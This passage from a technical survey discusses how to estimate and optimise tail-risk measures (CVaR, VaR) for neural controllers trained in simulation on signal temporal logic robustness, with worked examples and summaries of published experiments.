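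Small batches also bias the CVaR estimate downward. Suppose the costs are uniform between 0 and 1, so that the CVaR at a = 0.1 is 0.95. In a batch of ten, the estimate is the largest cost, which averages 0.909. In a batch of 100, it is the mean of the ten largest costs, which averages 0.946. The bias arises because α is chosen to minimize the expression on the sample, and the sample minimum is on average lower than the minimum for the true distribution.

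The gradient has the same problem. Averaging the updates from a thousand batches of ten runs removes most of the noise but none of the bias, so the controller learns to reduce the expected worst cost among ten runs. In 35% of such batches, no run belongs to the true worst tenth. Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias of their gradient estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. The bias of Hong and Liu's pathwise estimate shrinks faster than 1/√N, although it too can be large in tiny samples. Their formula includes the run at the quantile, so with ten runs and a = 0.2 it adds three slopes and divides by two.

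One way to avoid the bias is to make α an extra trainable number and minimize α + E[max(Z − α, 0)] / a over α and the weights together. For a given α, this is an average over runs, so its gradient is unbiased even for a batch of one. However, α can lag behind as the controller changes. If α is above every cost in a batch, the controller gets no gradient from that batch.

A flat tail is a harder problem, because more runs don't help. Suppose a is 0.1 and 12% of a car's runs hit the wall, each with the maximum cost of 0.30. The VaR and the CVaR are then both 0.30. Z − VaR is zero for every run in the tail in the score-function formula, and every slope is zero in the pathwise formula. The estimators are correct here, since reducing crashes from 12% to 11% of runs leaves the CVaR at 0.30. But a controller early in training may crash in half its runs, and the gradient of the CVaR then doesn't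 show how to improve it. The gradient of the average cost would, because the average falls with every crash avoided. The designer could also make the cost of a crash depend on something that varies among crashes, such as the speed of impact.

### The gradient of VaR

The gradient of VaR has a similar form, ∇VaR = E[ ∇Z | Z = VaR ], but it depends only on runs whose cost exactly equals the VaR. When the cost is continuous, such runs have probability zero.

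The obvious approach is to differentiate the sampled cost at position βN, which is run 8 in the ten-run example, but this gives the slope of only a single run. Simulating another 10,000 runs would locate the quantile more precisely, but the estimate would still be one run's slope and about as noisy as before. Reducing the noise requires averaging over runs with nearby costs. Those runs belong to slightly different quantiles, so averaging over a wider range of costs reduces noise but adds bias.

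This compromise slows convergence. *Conditional monte carlo estimation of quantile sensitivities* gives rates no better than N^(−1/3) and N^(−2/5) for two estimators of this kind. Cutting the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many runs at the slower rate and about 316 times as many at the faster one, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average. The paper improves on both rates by calculating the effect of part of the randomness exactly, with portfolio credit risk as an example. A neural network in a feedback loop probably has less of the structure that makes such a calculation possible.

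The score-function method computes ∇VaR by dividing the gradient of the probability of exceeding the current VaR by the density of costs at the VaR. This density must also be estimated from the sample. When few costs lie near the VaR, the estimate is small and uncertain, so dividing by it magnifies every error.

Certified bounds on the VaR have the same defect, because each one equals a single sampled cost. With the formula that Cleaveland and colleagues use, the gradient flows only through the run at position (β + c)N in order of cost, or through no run if the bound is infinite. With the sample maximum, it flows only through the worst run.

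### The gradient of the certified CVaR bound

The certified bound on CVaR from the previous section is [ε·b + (a − ε)·T] / a, where b is the largest possible cost, T is the average cost of the worst fraction a − ε of the sample, and ε = √(ln(1/δ)/2N). Only T depends on the controller. The constant b has weight ε/a in the bound and contributes nothing to the gradient, and neither do the runs between the worst fraction a − ε and the worst fraction a.

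For a = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 2.996 and ε is √(1.498/N). At N = 1,000, ε is 0.0387, which leaves a fraction a − ε = 0.0613 of the runs. The bound therefore gives full weight to 61 runs and about a third of that weight to one more, whereas the plain estimate would use 100. At N = 149, ε is 0.1003, which exceeds a, so every term in the bound's sum is zero, the bound equals b, and the gradient is zero. At N = 150, the gradient is only 0.07% of the worst run's slope.

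| Trajectories N | Runs with gradient, certified bound | Runs with gradient, plain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 15 |
| 300 | 9 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 413 | 500 |
| 50,000 | 4,726 | 5,000 |

At β = 0.99 a training loop would have to simulate at least 14,979 runs for every update to get any gradient.

Where the bound has a gradient, a plain estimate can supply the same information. At N = 1,000, the bound's gradient is 0.61 times the gradient of the average cost of the worst 6.1% of runs. The engineer can target this more extreme tail directly by setting a = 0.061 in the plain estimate, and can offset the factor of 0.61 by changing the step size. The certified bound therefore adds little as a training objective. The engineer can train on the plain estimate and then compute the bound on fresh runs.

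Cleaveland and colleagues point out that a designer can enforce a cap b by clipping the cost, so that any run with a cost above b counts as exactly b. Clipping at 5 cm instead of 30 cm would make the bound much tighter, but the bound would then apply to the clipped cost. Every run worse than 5 cm would also have a slope of zero, so the worst runs would no longer affect a pathwise update.

### Passing gradient through a minimum

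The robustness value of a run is itself a minimum. If the simulator records the car's distance to the wall ten times a second for seven seconds, the value depends on only one of those 70 distances, and the other 69 get no gradient. All steering commands before the closest moment still get a gradient, because they helped bring the car there, but later commands get none. Suppose the car passes the inner corner at 0.40 m and then the outer wall at 0.41 m. The update moves the car away from the corner, possibly towards the outer wall. The outer wall may then be the closest point on the next run, which would reverse the update.

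With nested STL formulas, the gradient reaches even fewer time steps. In the left half of the pipeline formula, it reaches only the best moment of the worst window. The "and" between the two halves takes another minimum, so while the vehicle's worst fault is being too close, the times when it was too far away contribute no gradient.

The usual remedy is to replace each minimum with a smooth function. Meng and Fan (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, train controllers with

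softmin(x₁, …, x_m) = −(1/k) · ln( e^(−k·x₁) + … + e^(−k·x_m) ),

and a matching soft maximum. Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Encoder-Decoder Structured Networks*, smooth the robustness value with the same kind of function. They credit software such as STLCG, a toolbox that computes robustness values in a form neural network libraries can differentiate, with speeding up this line of work. Every value now receives gradient, in proportion to e^(−k·x), so moments close to the wall count most.

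The sum inside the logarithm is at least its largest term and at most m times that term, so the soft minimum lies below the true minimum by at most ln(m)/k. Meng and Fan use k = 500. With 70 distances in metres, the error is then at most 0.85 cm, but a moment 1 cm farther from the wall than the closest one gets 0.7% of the closest moment's weight, so in practice this is still close to a hard minimum. With k = 10, a moment 10 cm farther away gets 37% of the closest moment's weight, so much more of the run contributes to the gradient, but the error can be as large as 42 cm, which is more than the clearance the specification requires.

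The direction of the error also matters. The exact robustness value is sound, meaning that a positive value implies the run satisfies the formula. A soft minimum is never above the true one, so a formula made only of "always" and "and" stays sound. A soft maximum overestimates the true one by up to ln(m)/k, so it can make a violation look like a success. If L = 10 m and an underwater vehicle stays at d = 9.9 m throughout a five-second window sampled 50 times, every value of d − L is −0.1 and the run violates the formula. With k = 10, the soft maximum is −0.1 + ln(50)/10 = +0.29. With k = 500, it is −0.09, which has the right sign. In a nested formula, the errors of successive maxima add up.

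A designer can restore soundness by subtracting the largest possible error, or by using a weighted average with weights e^(k·x) as the soft maximum, since an average can't exceed the true maximum. This may not be worth doing during training, because if the final test computes robustness with exact minima and maxima, an unsound training score can waste effort but can't produce a false certificate.

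Meng and Fan's loss is also closer to a risk measure than its description suggests. It averages max(0, γ − ρ) over the sampled starting states, with γ = 0.5, so runs with ρ of at least 0.5 contribute nothing. Since Z = −ρ, this is E[max(Z − α, 0)] with α fixed at −0.5, which is the expectation in the CVaR formula. Dividing it by a and adding α gives an upper bound on the CVaR of their smoothed cost for any a. To train on CVaR, their method would need one more trainable parameter, α.

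The score-function gradient avoids this problem because it doesn't use the slope of Z. The minima and maxima can therefore stay exact, but even actions taken long after the closest moment get credit or blame.

### Passing gradient through the simulator

Computing a pathwise gradient requires backpropagating from the worst moment to the first action. *Improving generalization of robot locomotion policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the recursion. The gradient with respect to the state at one time step is the gradient at the next step multiplied by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. In a closed loop, the Jacobian must also include the controller's reaction to the changed state.

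These factors multiply over a long run. If each step stretches a small disturbance by 5%, the gradient grows 30-fold over 70 steps and 17,000-fold over 200. If each step shrinks it by 5%, only 0.004% remains after 200 steps, and the early actions have almost no effect on the update. In a chaotic system, individual slopes can be enormous while the gradient of the average cost stays moderate, because positive and negative slopes cancel. A batch of ordinary size has too few samples for this to happen.

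Jumps cause a different kind of failure, which *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a step function. Suppose a car crashes whenever its steering offset θ plus random noise w exceeds zero, where w is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0, half the runs crash, and increasing θ raises the crash probability at a rate of about 0.4/σ. But in any single run, a tiny change in θ doesn't change the outcome, so the slope is zero. The pathwise estimate averages these slopes, so it is zero no matter how many runs there are. Its sample variance is also zero, so the error doesn't show up in the data. The score-function estimate instead averages each run's cost multiplied by w/σ², and its expected value is the correct rate.

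Suh and colleagues prove more generally that, with normal noise on the actions, the score-function gradient is correct on average even if the dynamics and costs jump. Their proof for the pathwise gradient requires continuous dynamics and smooth costs. Hong and Liu's formula for CVaR has a similar requirement, since its first condition fails when a small change in a weight can change the cost abruptly.

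Jumps usually come from contact between solid objects, but a racing car that steers by lidar also encounters them without touching anything. Near a corner, a lidar ray that was hitting the near wall can pass its edge and hit the far wall instead. The reading then jumps by metres, and so does the steering command. A simulator may also drop rays at random to imitate beams that fail to return. This only adds noise to the pathwise gradient if the chance of a dropped ray is the same everywhere. If the chance depends on where the car is, for example because more beams are lost at shallow angles, the pathwise gradient omits the effect of steering on how many rays are dropped.

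Many simulators replace a jump with a steep ramp, which makes the pathwise gradient correct in principle, but the slope is then zero in nearly every run and huge in a few. Suh and colleagues call the result empirical bias. Their simplest example is a quantity that equals 1/p with probability p and is otherwise zero, so its average is 1. With p = 0.001, a batch of 100 contains only zeros about 90% of the time. In those batches, the estimate and its apparent error are both zero. A gentler ramp reduces this problem but makes the simulated friction or contact less realistic.

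Meng and Fan smooth such switches with a hyperbolic tangent, so that near a switch the next state blends the two possible next states. The controller then trains on slightly altered dynamics, so the final test should use the original switch.

### What the experiments measured

Suh and colleagues compared the two gradients on small simulated systems. In one, a block had to push another to a target over 200 time steps, with the contact between them modeled as a spring. The pathwise gradient did better when the spring was soft (stiffness 10), and the score-function gradient did better when it was stiff (stiffness 1,000). On a double pendulum, which is chaotic, the pathwise gradient became the noisier of the two as the run grew longer. In a tennis task, a controller with 21 parameters had to bounce balls towards a target. It succeeded when trained with score-function gradients but still missed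 many balls when trained with pathwise gradients.

In the examples with jumps, optimization with the pathwise gradient often led to a worse solution, rather than just taking longer to reach the same one. When the task was to throw a ball past a wall, the optimization stalled in a region where every slope was zero. When a moving object had to strike a pivoting bar as effectively as possible, the gradient pushed the solution past the jump, so the object missed the bar.

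To combine the benefits of both gradients, Suh and colleagues take a weighted average of them. The pathwise gradient gets more weight when its sample variance is lower, but less when the two estimates differ by more than a set tolerance. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reran these experiments. They confirmed that the pathwise gradient fails near jumps, but found that the tolerance had to range from 0.005 to 100 million depending on the task. Their replacement method, which worked on all of these tasks with one setting, compares the spread of the costs with the spread of the slopes. When the costs vary widely but the slopes barely differ, there may be a hidden jump, so the method switches to the score-function gradient.

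Onoda and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that noise was the main obstacle on more standard robot benchmarks and that hidden bias mattered little. They trained a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant" with contacts 50 and 10 times stiffer, respectively, than in earlier work. On both, they got the best results by weighting the two gradients by their variances alone, separately at each time step and for each action, with no test for jumps. On the hopper, the score-function gradient alone beat the pathwise gradient alone.

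This is encouraging for pathwise training in general, but it probably doesn't carry over to risk. The benchmarks measure average total reward, which depends on every step of every run. CVaR averages only the worst runs, which are bad because of collisions and lost footing, so slopes are most likely to be wrong in the tail. Using only the tail also leaves fewer runs for estimating the variances that set the weights. A batch of 1,000 runs has 100 in its worst tenth, and if an informative slope appears in only one tail run in a thousand, it will usually be absent from those 100.

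Derivatives are now easier to obtain. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists Brax, MuJoCo, DiffTaichi and NVIDIA's Warp and Newton as simulators that provide them on graphics processors. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) applies simulator gradients to tasks written in linear temporal logic, which is related to STL but has no built-in robustness values.

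Other simulators remain black boxes. Cleaveland and colleagues had a detailed physics engine for the underwater vehicle, but it was too slow to generate much data, so they fitted a simpler, partly linear model and trained on that. An engineer could differentiate the simpler model, but the gradient would reflect only what the fit had captured. The score-function gradient is the natural choice for the engine itself, and its noise is predictable. Suh and colleagues bound its variance by a quantity that grows in proportion to the length of the run and the dimension of the noise, and does not depend on how steep the dynamics are. For CVaR with tail fraction a, the number of runs in that bound is effectively aN instead of N, so a tail fraction of 0.1 requires about ten times as many runs.

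The score-function gradient also needs a controller whose actions are random. The car and underwater controllers in the 2022 paper are deterministic once trained, so an engineer would have to add noise to their actions during training. Training would then reduce the risk of the noisy controller. Less noise makes the noisy controller behave more like the deterministic one, but the variance bound is proportional to 1/σ², so halving the noise level σ quadruples the bound.

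## Simulation experiments with risk in the training objective

An engineer can avoid differentiating the simulator by calculating the risk before training starts and storing it in a table. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) did this for the part of a control system that interprets camera images. Of the experiments in this section, theirs comes closest to what Cleaveland and colleagues proposed, because the risk in the training objective is calculated from the closed-loop system. However, the perception network doesn't choose the actions.

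In these experiments, a perception network estimates the state from images, and a fixed controller picks an action based on that estimate. Only the perception network is trained. Ordinary training penalizes errors by their size, but errors of the same size can have very different consequences. Suppose a pendulum is leaning 0.2 radians from the vertical. If the network estimates 0.4, the controller still pushes the pendulum back towards the vertical. If the network estimates 0, the controller applies no torque and the pendulum keeps falling.

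### The risk of a perception error

Corso and colleagues define a risk function R(s, ε) as the CVaR of the future cost if the network makes error ε in state s, assuming a probability distribution for later errors. A program computes it by distributional dynamic programming, working backwards from the last time step, where the state gives the cost directly. One step earlier, the program uses the controller and the dynamics to work out which states each pair of state and error can lead to. It then mixes the cost distributions of those next states in proportion to their probabilities, and repeats this back to the first step. Because the program keeps whole distributions instead of averages, one table gives the CVaR at every level β.

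The perception network then trains on

ordinary loss + λ · R(s, ŝ − s),

where s is the true state, ŝ is the network's estimate, and λ sets the weight of the risk term. The gradient needs only the slope of R with respect to the error. For the pendulum, Corso and colleagues fitted a small neural network to the table to get this slope. Every training image can contribute, since the tail average is already inside R. In contrast, the CVaR gradients in the previous section use only the worst runs in each batch.

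### The pendulum results

In the first experiment, the network estimated the pendulum's angle and speed from two consecutive noisy images. A run failed when the angle passed 45 degrees. The controller was a simple rule that keeps the pendulum upright when the estimates are perfect, so any failure from a recoverable starting state was due to perception. The cost was the angle after 20 steps, or one second.

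Corso and colleagues trained on 10,000 images and measured the mean time to failure over 100 runs of at most 500 steps. They ran five trials of this for each setting. The table gives the means and standard errors.

| Level β in the risk term | Mean time to failure (steps) |
|---|---|
| No risk term | 234 ± 62 |
| 0 | 492 ± 6 |
| 0.2 | 473 ± 18 |
| 0.5 | 486 ± 12 |
| 0.8 | 489 ± 8 |
| 0.99 | 391 ± 59 |

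The improvement is large, but the best result is at β = 0, where CVaR averages over all outcomes and equals the expected cost. The results from β = 0 to β = 0.8 are too close to rank with five trials each. So the experiment shows that training on the closed-loop consequences of an error helps, but not that concentrating on the tail helps further.

The result was worse at β = 0.99, which Corso and colleagues attribute to excessive pessimism. If the calculation assumes that nearly the worst errors will follow, the pendulum falls whatever the network does now. R is then almost the same for every current error, so its slope gives the network little to learn from, as with the flat tail in the previous section.

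The measure of success is also an average, so it doesn't show how often or how early runs fail, which matters to a designer who cares about the tail. A mean of 492 steps could come from 1.6% of runs failing immediately or from 16% failing at step 450.

### The aircraft results

The second experiment used a camera-based collision avoidance system. A network with 7.2 million weights searched simulated images for other aircraft. When it detected one, the controller could order a climb or a descent. Missed detections were the only errors in the risk calculation, and the cost was higher when the aircraft met with less vertical separation.

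An invented example shows how the risk term weights a missed detection. The cost is 150 minus the vertical separation in metres, as in the study. Detecting the other aircraft now leads to a separation of 120 m, a cost of 30. After a miss, there is a 90% chance that a later detection still gives 80 m, a cost of 70, and a 10% chance that the aircraft pass 10 m apart, a cost of 140. The expected cost after a miss is 77, so detecting the aircraft now lowers the expected cost by 47. At β = 0.9, the CVaR after a miss is 140, so detection lowers it by 110. If a collision is already unavoidable, detection doesn't lower the cost at any β, and the risk term gives the image no weight.

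The detector outputs a confidence p between 0 and 1 and reports an aircraft when p exceeds a threshold. Differentiating through the threshold would give zero almost everywhere. Corso and colleagues instead use

p · R(s, detected) + (1 − p) · R(s, missed),

whose slope with respect to p is the difference between the two risks. This pushes the network's confidence up most in the states where detection matters most.

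The experiments tested each design on 1,000 simulated encounters, with three trials per design. In every encounter, the two aircraft flew straight and nearly head-on, and would have come within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally of each other if neither had reacted. The baseline detector was trained on 10,000 images with the other aircraft placed uniformly across the field of view.

Adding the risk term alone gave what Corso and colleagues call "a slight increase in safety". Collecting more training images from risky states, which the next section covers, reduced near-collisions by 33%. The two together reduced them by 37%, the figure in the paper's abstract. For every 100 near-collisions with the baseline, about 67 remained with the new data, and adding the risk term removed about 4 of those, or 6%. With three trials, this further reduction could be partly chance.

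The reduction in collisions doesn't seem to come from the detector simply reporting aircraft more often, which would also produce more false alarms. On a separate set of 1,000 images, the network trained with the risk term found 37% of the aircraft and 82% of its reports were correct, compared with 38% and 78% for the baseline.

### One pass of feedback

The risk values come from a model of the closed-loop system in which random errors replace the perception network. For the aircraft, Corso and colleagues based these errors on the baseline detector, running 10,000 images through it and fitting the probability of detection in each state. They thus used information about a finished network to train a new one.

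Corso and colleagues did not recalculate the table and train again, although the new detector misses different aircraft, which changes the danger of each miss. They also say their method does not guarantee safety, so a system designed this way needs further testing before anyone deploys it.

The table also limits the method to systems with few state variables. The aircraft table covers about 108,000 states and took under ten seconds to calculate. A controller that reads 21 lidar rays could have a different error on each ray, and even 11 possible errors per ray would give 11^21 combinations. For the racing car, tabulating the CVaR for each combination of the car's state and steering command would be more practical. The state would have to include the smallest wall distance so far, because the robustness value depends on it. Such a table would have the same role as the critic in DDPG and TD3,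 but would store the distribution of costs instead of the expected reward. Calculating it would still require the nominal model's equations and an assumption about the lidar noise.

### Learning only from bad runs

Most attempts to train a controller directly on tail risk use the score-function gradient of Tamar and colleagues. EPOpt, a 2016 method, applied a similar idea to errors in the simulator by varying physical parameters such as mass and friction between runs and training on the worst runs.

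These methods simulate the closed-loop system and estimate its risk at every update, so the feedback is continual. But they measure the risk of the total reward rather than of a robustness value, and the estimate used in training has no certified bound.

Besides discarding most runs, the plain CVaR gradient has a flaw that Greenberg and colleagues named "blindness to success" in 2022, according to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026). If a controller happens to try a better way around a corner and the run goes well, that run isn't in the tail, so the update leaves it out. The gradient still discourages the actions in the bad runs, but it doesn't directly reinforce the action that worked.

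Greenberg and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first is to start by training on the average reward and gradually reduce the tail fraction to its target. This also helps when the tail is flat early in training. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, object that the controller may get stuck in behaviour that is good on average. The second remedy is to simulate dangerous conditions more often, which requires some control over the simulator's randomness. An engineer has this control over lidar noise in their own simulator, but not over randomness from the real world.

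### Capping the good runs

Mead and colleagues keep all the runs but cap each run's total reward R at C, so training uses min(R, C). They prove that maximizing the average of min(R, C) gives the controller with the best CVaR, provided that C equals that controller's VaR.

The proof splits any controller's runs into the worst fraction a and the rest. Capped rewards in the worst fraction can't average more than the best achievable CVaR, because capping never raises a reward, and those in the rest can't average more than C. The controller with the best CVaR reaches both limits, since the rewards in its worst fraction are at most C and the others are at least C. Any controller with the same capped average must also reach both limits, so it has the best CVaR.

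The VaR of the best controller is unknown during training, so Mead and colleagues move the cap C a small step towards the VaR of the current controller after each update. If C is far too high, it affects few runs and the method maximizes the ordinary average.

One of their test tasks is a betting game that shows why improving the average outcome and improving the tail can require opposite behaviour. A player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected outcome, 268 tokens, but the player ends with nothing 74% of the time, so the CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.2 is zero. Staking a fifth of the tokens each time gives an expected outcome of only 32 tokens but a CVaR of 17.3, more than the 16 tokens a player keeps by never betting.

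The flat-tail problem also appears in this game. When a learner bets everything, all runs in the worst fifth end at zero, so the plain CVaR gradient vanishes. A cap at the current VaR would also be zero, so every run would count the same. Mead and colleagues prevent this by keeping the cap C above the value of a very cautious strategy, which here is never betting and ending with 16 tokens. A winning run then counts as slightly more than 16 and a losing run as zero, so training can distinguish them.

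Such a minimum is harder to find for a controller whose specification only forbids things. If an underwater vehicle only had to avoid obstacles and started clear of them in still water, doing nothing might already be the best it could do. A cap above the value it achieves by doing nothing would then exceed the VaR of the best controller, and the proof would no longer apply. The requirement or the reward would also have to include progress along the pipeline.

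Mead and colleagues compared return capping with three baselines, measuring training by the number of simulated steps. One baseline maximized the average reward using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The others were the plain CVaR gradient and a version of it built on PPO. Because the CVaR baselines discard runs, they have either smaller batches or fewer updates, and Mead and colleagues used whichever worked better. Besides the betting game, the tasks included driving through a road network with random delays and crossing a maze where the shortest path passes a guard who imposes a random penalty. They report that capping consistently performed better than the baselines.

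### Learning quantiles from every step

Luo and Delage use a different way of writing CVaR, as the average of the quantiles in the tail. The training objective is

(1 − ω) · CVaR + ω · (average quantile in the tail),

with ω between 0 and 1. The two terms are equal, so ω doesn't change which controller is best. It changes how training estimates the gradient, because an algorithm can learn quantiles from single time steps instead of complete runs.

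A second network estimates, for each state and each level u, the total future reward that a fraction u of runs fall below. After every simulated step, the algorithm compares this estimate with the sum of the reward just received and the estimate for the next state at a randomly chosen level. For u = 0.1, it raises the estimate by 0.1 of a small step when the sum is higher and lowers it by 0.9 of a step when the sum is lower. These changes balance when one sum in ten is below the estimate, so the estimate settles at the 0.1 quantile.

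Every step of every run updates these estimates, even when the run succeeds. This also avoids the weakness of the sampled VaR gradient, which depends on the single run at the quantile. However, the update now relies on the second network, so that network's errors can misdirect the controller's training. Luo and Delage report that adding quantiles improved substantially on the plain CVaR gradient and consistently beat other existing methods. They chose tasks where a controller's behaviour shows whether it is avoiding risk.

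### From rewards to robustness values

These methods need a score that adds up over the run, while a robustness value is a minimum. For a requirement to stay clear of the walls, an engineer can turn the minimum into a sum by making the reward at each step the change in the smallest distance so far. If the distances are 0.60, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.40 m, the smallest distances so far are 0.60, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.40 m. The rewards are −0.10, 0 and −0.10, and adding them to the starting distance gives the minimum of 0.40 m. Mead and colleagues use a similar subtraction to spread a capped total over the steps of a run. For an STL formula with deadlines, the algorithm would have to track more than one past value.

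The controller with the best CVaR may also need to remember how the run has gone, so Mead and colleagues give the network the total reward so far as an extra input. With the smallest wall distance as the score, this could lead the controller to drive closer to walls after a near miss. Once the car has passed 5 cm from a wall, passing another at 10 cm leaves the score unchanged, so training would not reward the controller for staying farther away for the rest of the run. Luo and Delage train controllers without this memory, which may be the better choice here even if the CVaR is slightly worse.

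### Controllers trained on STL robustness

Other researchers train controllers directly on STL robustness values by differentiating them. This brings the training objective closer to the quantity that Cleaveland and colleagues verify, but the objective is usually an average.

In *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Serizawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) maximize the expected robustness value over random starting states and obstacles, minus a control cost. A large margin on an easy run can therefore make up for a violation on a hard one.

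They also describe a cause of hard runs that would remain if training targeted the tail instead of the average. In their example, a vehicle has to get around an obstacle. The best path passes to the right when the starting angle is 0 or 30 degrees, but to the left when it is 60 degrees. The best action therefore changes abruptly somewhere between 30 and 60 degrees, which a single network has difficulty learning. To solve this, they group similar paths, train a separate controller for each group, and train another network to choose between the controllers. Minimizing CVaR might reveal that the worst runs start near the switch, but a single network could still have trouble learning to handle them.

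Meng and Fan's objective comes closer to optimizing the tail. Their cutoff at a robustness value of γ = 0.5 is a fixed return cap. The proof by Mead and colleagues shows that if the best controller's robustness is at or below 0.5 on the worst 30% of starting states and at or above 0.5 on the rest, the objective selects for the best CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.3, apart from the smoothing. On another task, the same γ would correspond to a different tail fraction.

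In experiments on a driving task, raising γ from 0 increased the share of short stretches of driving that satisfied the formula. On new starting states, the share was 78.8% with γ = 0, 91.2% with γ = 0.1 and 95.7% with γ = 0.5, and it changed little from there up to γ = 1. With γ = 0, a run stops contributing to the training objective as soon as it satisfies the formula, however narrowly, so a small change in the starting state can turn it into a violation. Training for some margin, with γ above 0, therefore also raised the success rate.

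The same task shows how the size of the training set affects overfitting. With 800 starting states in the training set, the success rate was 94.1% on those states and 83.6% on new ones. With 50,000, it was 95.7% on both. In the smaller experiment, estimating the failure rate from the training states would therefore give 5.9%, compared with 16.4% on new states.

Meng and Fan compared their method with reinforcement learning, model-based learning and conventional planning on six tasks. They trained the ordinary reinforcement learning baselines with five random seeds and three kinds of reward, one of which was the robustness value. On the three tasks with simple dynamics or formulas, the new controller on its own scored about 3% below the best method. On the three harder tasks, it beat most baselines by 8% to 45%, although a sampling-based planner did slightly better on two of them. With a backup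 planner that takes over when the controller predicts a violation, the combined system beat the sampling-based planner on every task.

The backup mattered most under conditions absent from training. When Meng and Fan moved one obstacle and enlarged another on a ship task, the controller stayed safe 6% of the time alone and 100% of the time with the backup. To find out whether the training objective made the network safer, a designer therefore has to measure the risk of the network alone as well as that of the combined system.

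### Constraints instead of a risk term

*Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds the specification into the network. The network's last layer solves a small optimization problem at every time step and outputs only actions that satisfy constraints derived from control barrier functions, which must stay at or above zero throughout the run.

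For example, suppose a vehicle starts 8 m outside a region and has to enter it within five seconds. Let h be its distance inside the region, so h = −8 at the start. The layer can enforce h + 9 − 2t ≥ 0. This holds at the start, where the left side is 1. At t = 5, it requires h ≥ 1, so the vehicle must have entered the region by then. Training adjusts numbers such as the 9 and the 2, as well as the actions the network proposes.

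Liu and colleagues define the task as finding the actions with the highest robustness value, minus a control cost, from each sampled starting state. This avoids a choice between average and tail. In principle, no such choice is necessary, because a controller that achieved the lowest possible cost Z from every starting state would also have the lowest average, VaR and CVaR. The choice matters when improving some runs makes others worse, for instance because the network is too small or because the sensors don't show which situation the car is in. With lidar noise, the same scan can come from two positions that call for different steering.

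The guarantee in this method comes from the constraints, and it holds only if the equations of motion are correct and the optimization problem has a solution at every step. Tight limits on the actions can make the constraints contradict one another, so training also rewards the network for keeping the problem solvable. Liu and colleagues report higher robustness in simulation than with fixed constraints. The method does not allow requirements that use "or" or nested operators such as "always eventually". The pipeline requirement in the first section contains both, so the guarantee would not cover it.

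None of the studies in this section trains a controller on the CVaR of an STL robustness value and then certifies the result on fresh runs. Meng and Fan use nearly this objective, but they report success rates instead of a risk bound. On the two ship tasks, they tested with 20 trajectories. A 95% certificate at β = 0.9 needs at least 29, even if every trajectory satisfies the formula.

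## Simulation experiments that feed results back without a gradient

A verification result can also change training without a gradient. It can determine which controller to keep, which situations the controller trains on, or how much safety counts relative to reward. None of these uses requires the slope of the risk, so the simulator can be a black box and the robustness values can keep their exact minima and maxima. But without a slope, the risk value doesn't indicate which way to change each network weight.

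### Sampling controllers and keeping the best

In the most basic version, Akella and colleagues draw controllers at random from a family, compute a certified CVaR bound for each, and keep the one with the lowest bound, without training a network. They prove that this controller probably ranks near the top of the family. A single random draw falls outside the best 1% with probability 0.99, so N draws all fall outside it with probability 0.99^N, which drops below 1% at N = 459. The best of 459 candidates is therefore in the top 1% with at least 99% confidence.

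The experiment used three simulated wheeled robots from the Robotarium, a robot testbed at Georgia Tech. The robots had 30 seconds to get within 10 cm of their goals while staying at least 15 cm apart. The search varied only four settings of the Robotarium's existing controller for this task: three steering gains and one constant in the filter that prevents collisions. Each of the 459 candidates ran 149 times from random starts to random goals, for 68,391 runs in total. The best candidate had a CVaR bound of −0.149 at β = 0.9, meaning an average robustness of at least 0.149 in the worst tenth of runs. Its VaR and CVaR were both better than those of the Robotarium's default controller.

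With so few runs per candidate, the bound depends on a single run. After 149 runs, one can be 95% confident that at most 2% of all runs cost more than the worst one observed. This 2% is a fifth of the 10% tail, so the bound works out as

0.8 · (worst observed cost) + 0.2 · (largest possible cost).

The largest possible cost is the same for every controller, so the search ranked them by their worst run out of 149. Another 149 runs could change the order. The percentile guarantee therefore applies to a controller's rank by this noisy bound, which may differ from its rank by true risk.

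The 95% confidence in the winner's bound also does not account for choosing the winner from 459 candidates. Correcting for that choice would take 452 runs per candidate instead of 149. Running only the winner another 149 times would take much less computation.

The number of parameters doesn't enter the calculation, so 459 draws would also be enough for a network with 5,600 weights. But a controller that beats 99% of a family can still be useless if nearly all of the family is useless. Suppose a controller works only when every parameter lies in the correct half of its range. With four parameters, one controller in 16 works, so the top 1% all work. With 30 parameters, only about one in a billion works, so almost all of the top 1% fail, and finding a working controller with 99% confidence would take about five billion draws. Real networks have many equivalent settings of their weights, so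 this example exaggerates the difficulty, but a network with random weights is still very unlikely to steer a car around a corner.

A better family to search is a set of trained networks. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, choose among networks with similar rewards by checking properties such as "do not turn towards a close obstacle". Their program divides the possible sensor readings into small boxes and reports the percentage of this space where the network violates the property. To save time, it samples points in each box instead of proving bounds. In one test, a network's output varied over a range of 0.0091. A formal verifier's bounds allowed a range of 11, while sampling gave 0.0063. Sampling was much closer, but it underestimated the range, so it could miss violations. The percentage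 also covers only single decisions and gives rare readings the same weight as common ones, so it could help to shortlist controllers but can't replace a closed-loop risk estimate.

### Choosing training data by risk

Corso and colleagues used their risk table to decide which images a perception network should train on, as well as adding it to the training loss. As before, R(s, ε) is the risk of making error ε in state s. They give each state the weight

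w(s) = (the largest R(s, ε) over all errors ε) − R(s, 0).

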